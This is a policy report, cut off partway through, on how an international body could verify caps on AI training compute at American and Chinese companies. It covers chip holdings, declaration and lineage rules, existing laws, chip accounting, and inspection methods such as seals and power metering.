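# Verifying limits on AI training compute at private companies in the United States and China

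## What would be limited, and which companies would be checked

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A compute cap would be an international legal limit on the training compute of any model. No treaty contains such a cap, although several research groups have drafted agreements that would govern AI development through the hardware it needs. If a treaty with a cap bound the United States and China, an international verification body would have to check whether a small number of private companies were complying.

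The reasons for limiting compute rather than dangerous capabilities themselves are mostly practical. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists, whereas chips are physical objects that few firms know how to make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that only ASML of the Netherlands builds the lithography machines. But they warn that the compute required for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. If it does, a fixed cap would prevent less each year, and lowering the cap would extend it to more and smaller actors, whose facilities are harder to find.

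### Training compute and the cap

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running models. A large training run divides its work among many thousands of them, linked by a fast network into a cluster. The training compute of the run is

C = N × P × u × t

where N is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, t the running time in seconds, and u the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is always well below 1, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

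Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates this number by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100s. The calculation uses the chips' specifications, and Epoch warns that performance in real use can differ from them.

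Drafters can state a limit as a total, in FLOP, or as a processing speed, in FLOP per second. An inspector could in principle check a limit on speed by counting the chips a company owns. Counting chips is not enough to check a limit on the total, because the same cluster can stay under it one month and break it the next, depending on how the company uses it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats an oversized data centre and an oversized training run as separate violations. A compute cap forbids only the run, so the data centre stays lawful and the verification body has to learn something about the work done inside it.

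A workable cap would also need a rule for which operations count toward one model, since developers train in stages and build new models on old ones. Without such a rule, a company could split a large run into smaller ones and declare each compliant.

Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. The examples below use ceilings of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, ten and a hundred times that figure.

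### Who holds the chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch, which bases them on chip vendors' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten give a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them and attributed a further 1.12 million to China as a single category. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the total, or some 3 million chips, although it searched only for large sites.

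Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but the figures are probably in H100-equivalents. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch says Google has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The five American companies are hyperscalers, which run very large data centres and, in most cases, rent out part of them.

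These figures go out of date quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch analysis from November 2026, Li estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year. More recent estimates by country come second-hand from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. It reports an Epoch finding that the United States received about 72% of the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and 78% in the first half of 2026, while China received less than 10% over the whole period. Those shares measure where the hardware went, which may differ from who owns it, but they also show the United States ahead of China.

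The Chinese figure needs more care than the American one because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's category covers chips that it infers vendors sold to companies based in mainland China, which need not be government-owned. Epoch cites an estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024, but doubts that smuggling could reach the millions needed to close much of the gap. Rented computing is a larger omission. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, estimates that rented foreign data centres supplied roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute that Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models. A verification body that looked only inside China would miss this rented compute.

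China's domestic sites are also smaller. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in the country by AI computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the campus has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee.

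The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier laboratories (companies that train the most capable models), rent almost all of their computing from cloud companies. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch estimated how much five laboratories had at their disposal in December 2025, for all purposes together:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% interval |
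|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or about 30% of the world total. The rest serves other cloud customers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and many smaller uses. Much of this capacity could train a large model if its owners chose to, so the list of companies to check would have to extend beyond the famous laboratories to include the hyperscalers, large cloud firms such as CoreWeave, and their Chinese counterparts.

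Google DeepMind may have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch cannot narrow this range because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Outside estimates this imprecise can show that a company is large enough to breach a cap, but not whether it has done so.

### Why private ownership matters

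A treaty binds the states that join it, but the chips, the records of what ran on them and the secrets in the code belong to companies. Those companies are not parties to the treaty and have no duty to cooperate with the verification body until their own government passes a law requiring it. Some national laws already require developers to report to their own government on their largest models, but requiring them to admit foreign inspectors would go much further.

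One training run can also involve several companies. A laboratory knows what it trained. The cloud company that rents it the chips knows which machines were busy and for how long, but perhaps not what they were computing. A developer or a group of outside investors may own part of the data centre; Epoch notes in *AI Chip Owners* that such joint ventures hold some of the computing it assigns to a single technology company. A company can also have more than one role. SpaceX, for example, trains models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. An inspector may therefore need records from two or three firms to reconstruct a single run, and those firms may be competitors whose contracts forbid them to share information.

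Much of the technical literature sets this problem aside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which every chip above a threshold sits in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site and tamper-proof cameras. They judge it technically sufficient to prevent violations there, but say they do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. Wasil and colleagues class data-centre inspections as a method that requires a nation to grant access, and they expect some states to find them intrusive. In the United States and China, inspections would require several consents, beginning with the nation's. Governments' and armed forces' own clusters would need separate arrangements.

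The main precedent for international inspection of private industry is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and which both the United States and China have joined. The convention covers civilian commercial plants because many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Each member state sets up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and forwards them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the plants and check them against the declarations, under rules that protect confidential business information. Members can also request challenge inspections, at short notice, of sites they suspect in other member states. A compute cap would involve a similar legal chain from company to government to international body, but its inspectors could not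 take and analyse samples as chemical inspectors do, because a finished computation leaves behind only the company's records and the trained model.

### A cap that spared the supplier states

A cap could in principle exempt the United States and China, the main supplier states, and bind every other country. Supplier states are those whose firms or laws control the supply of advanced AI chips or of the computing built on them. This would be easier to run, because the supplier states could enforce the cap through export licences and would not have to open their own companies to outside inspection.

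States that depend on foreign chips would have good reason to call a training cap discriminatory if it exempted their suppliers, and recent American policy gives the complaint some substance. ChinaTalk describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that requires exporters to get a licence before shipping any advanced AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, so that chips do not reach China through third countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. A few days later, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). If Indonesia or Brazil accepted a cap as well, it would give up the right to train large models while the states that ration its chips kept theirs. Non-nuclear states have made a similar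 complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades.

Five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, so a cap that exempted the United States would miss most of what it was meant to limit. This is as damaging to the idea as the politics. A single cap for everyone would answer the most serious part of the objection, but not all of it, because developers in the supplier states would presumably keep the models they had trained before it took effect.

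### Where diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI risk, but not a cap on training compute. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and the current series of talks opened in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the end of that month's summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text used "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts, and neither quoted passage mentions limits on training. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was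 unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the purpose on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under this arrangement, each government keeps control of its own companies and neither is required to show the other anything.

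Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

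Trump went a little further in public, announcing on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would be or when negotiations might start. He told NBC that the two men favoured guardrails at least on a minimal basis, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece reports this in *Τραμπ*, crediting Reuters. This was a change of tone for a president who had long resisted AI regulation. But he has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, which would seem to rule out an international inspectorate.

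Competition over chips continued throughout. The November export rule, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, also requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of late November, neither government had announced a ceiling on training compute or a right for anyone to inspect a company.

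### A firm with a million chips

Because there is no agreed ceiling, an invented company can help show what inspectors would face. Suppose it holds 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that, at the end of 2025, Anthropic had somewhat more than this and Meta's laboratory had almost exactly this much. The figure is also close to the 1.12 million in Epoch's data for all Chinese companies combined.

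Assume that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and that utilisation is about 40%. Each then performs 4×10^14 FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs 3.46×10^19 FLOP a day and the whole firm 3.46×10^25. Dividing a ceiling by the daily rate gives the time the firm would need to reach it:

| Share of the firm's chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
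|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| One tenth | 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |

The top row is an extreme case. No company would stop serving its customers and halt all its research to train one model, and few could make all their chips, spread across many buildings, work together efficiently. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and R&D. It also estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

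Other errors would make the table's figures too high. The assumed peak speed is roughly the H100's rating for 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch understands that major laboratories now widely train in 8-bit formats, in which the chip is about twice as fast. At the same utilisation, that would halve every figure in the table. Fleets also grow, and OpenAI's went from an estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, about a tenth of the example firm's, to seventeen times as many two years later.

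The bottom row shows why the large companies come first. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centres above that size. A hidden site just below that size would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP and nearly eight years to reach 10^27. It would reach 10^25 in only 29 days, so a ceiling that low would make the number of places worth searching very large.

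A verification body should worry most about the middle row, because a large company could plausibly reassign a tenth of its fleet without any visible change outside its buildings. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP and the company reported quarterly, it could start a forbidden run the day after one report and finish it two months before the next was due.

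## What companies and their governments would have to declare

A declaration is a formal statement of the AI chips a company holds and the training runs it carries out. Under a compute cap, the company would file it with its host government, meaning the government on whose territory or under whose law it operates. That government would pass it on to the verification body, as happens under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Quarterly filings alone would come too late to stop a short run, so the treaty would need both a periodic inventory of chips and notice of each large run before it began.

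Published treaty drafts differ considerably in how much states would have to declare. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but it leaves outside investigation to a protocol that states would still have to negotiate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a later draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each state 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, chip types, quantities, network links and, where available, serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice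 before moving any AI chips.

Under MIRI's draft, a developer also could not start a training run above 10^22 FLOP until its government had reported the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, and until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility had both approved the run in writing. Much of this is required because the draft also restricts the techniques developers may use, and inspectors would have to read the code to check that. A treaty that only capped compute could require less.

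### What a declaration would contain

A workable declaration would probably need five kinds of record:

| Record | Contents | What the verification body could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by site | Location, type, number, serial numbers, network links | Calculate the most computation the site could perform |
| Receipts and disposals | Dates, supplier or recipient, serial numbers, proof of destruction | Match each movement against the other party's records |
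| Training runs | Start, end, chips used, number format, total FLOP | Compare each run with the cap and with the site's capacity |
| Model lineage | The weights each run started from and ended with, and any models that supplied training data | Add up the computation behind a model across several runs |
| Other use | Chip-hours spent serving customers, on experiments, idle or under repair | Find out how much capacity remains unexplained |

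The scheme depends on the last row because a company cannot prove directly that it did not carry out a secret run, and can only show that its chips were used for other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

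To rule out one run of 10^26 FLOP, the example firm with a million H100-equivalents would have to account for nearly 97% of its chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. At the speed assumed earlier, one chip performs 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run would take about 69 million of the firm's 2.16 billion chip-hours. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the firm could leave almost a third of its chip-hours unexplained, and with a ceiling of 10^25, only about 0.3%.

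### Per run, per model or per company

The simplest cap to write would apply to each training run, but it would also be easy to evade. Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP per run and a company wants a model trained with three times as much. It could declare four runs:

| Run | Starting weights | FLOP in this run | Total behind the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random numbers | 0.9×10^26 | 0.9×10^26 |
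| B | Final weights of A | 0.9×10^26 | 1.8×10^26 |
| C | Final weights of B | 0.9×10^26 | 2.7×10^26 |
| D | Final weights of C | 0.3×10^26 | 3.0×10^26 |

Each declared figure is true and below the ceiling, but the four runs produced one model. The verification body can tell this only from the column of starting weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A company can identify a file of weights without handing it over by declaring its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. If the hash of run B's starting weights matches the hash of run A's final weights, the verification body adds together the compute used in the two runs.

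Fingerprints work only if the company is honest about which file it used. A company could change a single weight to get a completely different fingerprint, or falsely claim that run B started from random numbers. Catching this would require checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A language model that starts from random numbers produces gibberish at first, so an early checkpoint that already writes fluent text could not have come from a fresh start. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to provide checkpoints on request. Its ceiling applies to each run separately, so the main obstacle to a chain like the one above is the requirement that inspectors approve every run over 10^22 FLOP in advance.

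A cap on the cumulative compute behind each model seems to be the only version that limits the right quantity, and it makes lineage the most important record in the declaration. A cap on each company's total compute would need no lineage records, but the example firm's ordinary work would use up an annual allowance of 10^26 FLOP in three days. An allowance large enough for that work would leave room for many forbidden models. Companies could also get around a company-wide cap by splitting a run with a subsidiary or partner.

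EU law counts training compute cumulatively for the largest models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights they build on. The same applies when developers merge several models, so they cannot lower their total by splitting a run into copies that are trained in parallel and averaged afterwards.

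### Which operations count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns from massive amounts of varied data, from post-training, which then refines the model. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. It may also use synthetic data, which algorithms generate to imitate real-world data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether compute thresholds should cover only pre-training or also post-training and even running the finished model.

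Leaving out post-training would give companies a reason to move their effort there. MIRI's draft avoids this by defining a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before the developer updates its weights. A company could still argue that only the updates count as training, because producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering customers.

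The European Commission has a broader rule, under which developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. The exceptions are more awkward:

- Developers need not count compute spent on synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Under a cap, a company could exploit this by publishing the data it had generated.
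- They need not count evaluations and other purely diagnostic work.
- They may leave out work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory work.

MIRI's definition, by contrast, covers large-scale searches for good training settings if they update a model's parameters. The difference matters because experiments may use more compute than final training runs, as Epoch AI estimated they did at OpenAI in 2024. Whichever definition the treaty used, companies would have to declare the chip-hours they spent on experiments, or they could hide a training run by reporting it as an experiment.

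Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, is harder still. The smaller model may share no weights with the larger one, so fingerprints will not connect them, and only a record of where the training data came from would show the link. The EU includes the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

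That rule works for a threshold that triggers paperwork, but applying it to a hard cap could ban a great deal of harmless work. Any small model distilled from a system that already exceeds the cap would be illegal, however little compute its own training used. MIRI's draft addresses a related problem, models that existed before the agreement, by not counting their earlier training. It treats any further training of them as post-training, which has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. A similar allowance for distillation would be possible, though a developer might then spread its gains over several generations of student models.

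Declarations would also need a rule for counting operations in different number formats. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that would leave out most modern training, because developers now work mainly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Scher and colleagues count either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a company can't lower its count by switching to a lower precision.

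### The caps in the treaty drafts

Both drafts would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the lower ceiling used in the examples here. Below that, Miotti would require regulation and safeguards from 10^21 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be lower than the training compute several companies had already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above their limit by the middle of 2025. They chose a low figure partly because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and partly because better algorithms will get more from each operation. Miotti expects the same trend and proposes a cap that states would review every year. Both caps could change, and MIRI's draft would also let its technical body authorise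 larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Companies might misuse these exemptions, and inspectors would have to understand each exempted category.

A low cap makes verification much harder. The example firm, using all its chips, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes. The threshold for registering a cluster also has to fall with the cap. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, because a cluster that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same two-year margin would let clusters of up to 1,600 H100-equivalents go unregistered, and with a cap of 10^27, up to 16,000. A higher cap would spare universities and small firms from declaring anything.

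### Who declares when several companies are involved

When a laboratory rents its computing from a large cloud company, each should declare what it knows. The cloud company should list its chips and the hours each customer used them, the laboratory should list its training runs, and their governments should compare the two lists.

Cloud companies already hold much of the necessary information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data probably allow a provider to estimate how much compute a customer used and to recognise large-scale training. The provider cannot determine finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. The paper also insists that a company training on its own machines should not avoid reporting by treating the work as internal. Google, which is both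 a cloud provider and a laboratory, would have to file both the provider's and the laboratory's halves of the declaration.

Each provider's records cover only its own machines, so a laboratory could divide its computation between two clouds and its own cluster without any single record showing enough to attract attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies this gap both in billing data and in rules that require providers to verify their customers. Governments would have to combine the records of each customer and its subsidiaries under a single identity, and the verification body would have to do the same across borders.

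Each chip in a joint venture should be declared exactly once. If the investors filed the declarations, two equal partners might each declare half the chips, all of them or none. It would be safer to require the site's operator to file and to name the owners and tenants.

A company may also start from a model that somebody else trained. Under EU rules, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, as explained in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This rule would be too lenient under a cap, because three companies in succession could each add 30% and nearly double the total without any of them becoming responsible for the result.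 The last company to train the model would therefore have to declare the inherited compute along with its own.

When a company trains a model abroad, both the host government and the company's home government may claim authority over the training. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to see how often such claims would overlap. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the study uses as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, probably an underestimate because public information on China is scarce. The percentages are approximate because the data end in 2024 and more than half the projects had no identifiable operator. They still suggest that the US government could demand records for a large part of the computing done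 in other countries.

China's position is the reverse, because Chinese developers are often tenants abroad. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the computing capacity that Epoch tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model there, Malaysia could declare the chips and China could declare the training run, which would give the verification body accounts from two governments with different interests. If Malaysia stayed outside the treaty, the verification body would have only China's account.

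### What governments can already demand

Several existing laws require some of the information in the table of records above, but none requires all of it. The EU's AI Act comes closest on training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and state both the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these duties concern models that developers mean to place on the EU market, so they probably wouldn't cover a model that an American or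 Chinese company kept for its own use.

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule that covered hardware as well. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on very large training runs and on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. It also ordered cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

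Ansari reviewed the EU Act, the American order and the UK's voluntary arrangements in April 2026 and found that all three relied on figures the companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check whether the figures were accurate or whether companies had disclosed every relevant run. The Commission's new powers let it question companies more closely, but requesting a company's records still falls short of measuring what its chips did.

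American states have filled part of the federal gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do not have to file an inventory of chips or the FLOP of each run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits, but only from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers.

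Congress has bills before it but has passed no equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on the catastrophic risks of using frontier models internally. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no rule requires companies to disclose most information about the science of AI progress and the automation of AI research, so companies release it voluntarily and in limited form, if at all.

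Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Such a company may have to file its service with the regulator and pass a security assessment before launch, and officials can inspect its training data and algorithms. The US government lacks this power to inspect training. But a laboratory that trained a huge model without offering it to the public might have no obligations to the Chinese regulator under these rules. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance and gives independent evaluators no right of access.

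Voluntary promises in the United States have lately gone further than the law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed the more intrusive step of having outside evaluators work inside the laboratory, with access like an employee's to models in training. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI pledged to match it. A person with such access might well notice an undeclared run or a false claim about starting weights. But the proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, and an evaluator invited by a company would have no duty to report the company's FLOP to a foreign government.

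The US chip rule of 16 November 2026 would also produce a useful list of who is renting computing power. It requires foreign data centres that want advanced American chips to answer questions about their customers, and treats those that do not answer as potentially in violation. Because the rule takes a customer's ultimate parent company into account, a Chinese firm cannot avoid it just by renting through a foreign subsidiary. The trigger of about 760 H100s is strict, because a cluster that size would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier.

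ChinaTalk points out gaps in the rule. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can rent computing power in Virginia without triggering it. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt, and the Commerce Department will have to decide how to check that use. ChinaTalk also doubts that the department will enforce the rule vigorously. The records go to the American government, which does not have to share them with anyone.

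### Balancing the chips

With opening stocks, receipts and disposals, a verification body could balance a company's chips much as an auditor balances a warehouse. For the example firm, one reporting period might look like this:

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Declared at the start | 900,000 |
| Received | +130,000 |
| Transferred to other companies | −20,000 |
| Retired | −10,000 |
| **Total on the books** | **1,000,000** |
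| Found by a physical count | 992,000 |
| **Missing** | **8,000** |

A gap of 0.8% between the books and the inspectors' count would be unremarkable in most warehouses. Some of the chips may be under repair or in transit, and the inspectors may have miscounted. The books should list chips by model as well as in H100-equivalents, because 8,000 H100-equivalents could be only about 3,500 of Google's TPUv7 chips.

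If somebody had instead assembled the missing chips into a hidden cluster, it would perform 3.2×10^18 FLOP per second. It would reach the 10^24 cap in the treaty drafts in less than four days, 10^25 FLOP in about 36 days, 10^26 in a year and 10^27 in ten years. The same clerical gap could therefore be trivial under one cap and alarming under another, so the treaty would have to set the cap before it could set a tolerable error. The verification body also could not forgive a small gap each quarter and start afresh, since chips that stay missing keep computing. It would have to carry the shortfall forward until the company explained it.

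Transfers and retirements also need evidence. The 20,000 transferred chips should appear among another company's receipts. The 10,000 retirements are easier to fake, because a chip that a company has written off may still work. MIRI's draft treats broken and surplus chips as functional until its technical body certifies their destruction. If the firm had no certificates, the 10,000 chips would still count and the gap would grow to 18,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 160 days.

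The firm's original declaration is the weakest entry. If it had left out 50,000 chips, every later balance could still add up while those chips reached 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Manufacturers' shipment records can confirm newly received chips, but older chips are harder to trace because they have passed through resellers, leasing companies and several owners. Scher and colleagues propose that governments search distributors' sales and financial records and interview data-centre technicians to find these older chips, with international inspectors overseeing the process.

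## How a declared training run can be checked at the data centre

A company can mislead inspectors about a data centre mainly by understating a run it has declared, or by hiding a run on chips that are supposedly doing something else, such as answering customers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly distinguish checking declared work from looking for undeclared work. They describe six layers of verification for AI activity that occupies thousands of chips for months. One layer consists of security features built into the chips that log what the chips do. Two more use separate devices, namely network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence.

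Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers could verify compliance by itself if fully built, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But they expect that states could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. Between September and November 2026, researchers published tests of parts of the off-chip layers, mostly on single chips or in simulation.

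### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors can walk through a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. The count supplies N in the formula for training compute and, multiplied by the chips' peak speed and the time available, gives the most computation the site could have performed. At a small site, this may be enough to rule out a large run. A building with 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform only about 3×10^25 FLOP in a year, even with every chip always at peak speed, so it could not have hosted a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. The example firm's million H100-equivalents could perform 1,000 times as much, so a count there rules out almost no runs.

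Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared serial numbers instead of reading every chip's label. If 8,000 of a million declared chips are missing, a sample of 373 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

A chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit. A company with two sites could move chips from one to the other ahead of the inspectors, so inspectors would need to visit both at once or leave seals on the servers between visits. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a server, though it may only have been a technician replacing a faulty part. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state in the near future, and would add cameras, sensors or guards.

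Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This method is nearly ready. On-site inspection is ready now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

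### Metering the power

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on a data centre's electricity supply should help limit how much computation the company can hide. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip is multiplying, where the data sits in memory and the chip's voltage. The operator controls these factors, and the meter doesn't record them.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out what this means for a cheat. Suppose a company declares D operations, and honest work could use anywhere between e_low and e_high joules for each. The inspector has to accept a total based on the higher figure. The company can then run the declared work at the lower figure and spend the difference on hidden work:

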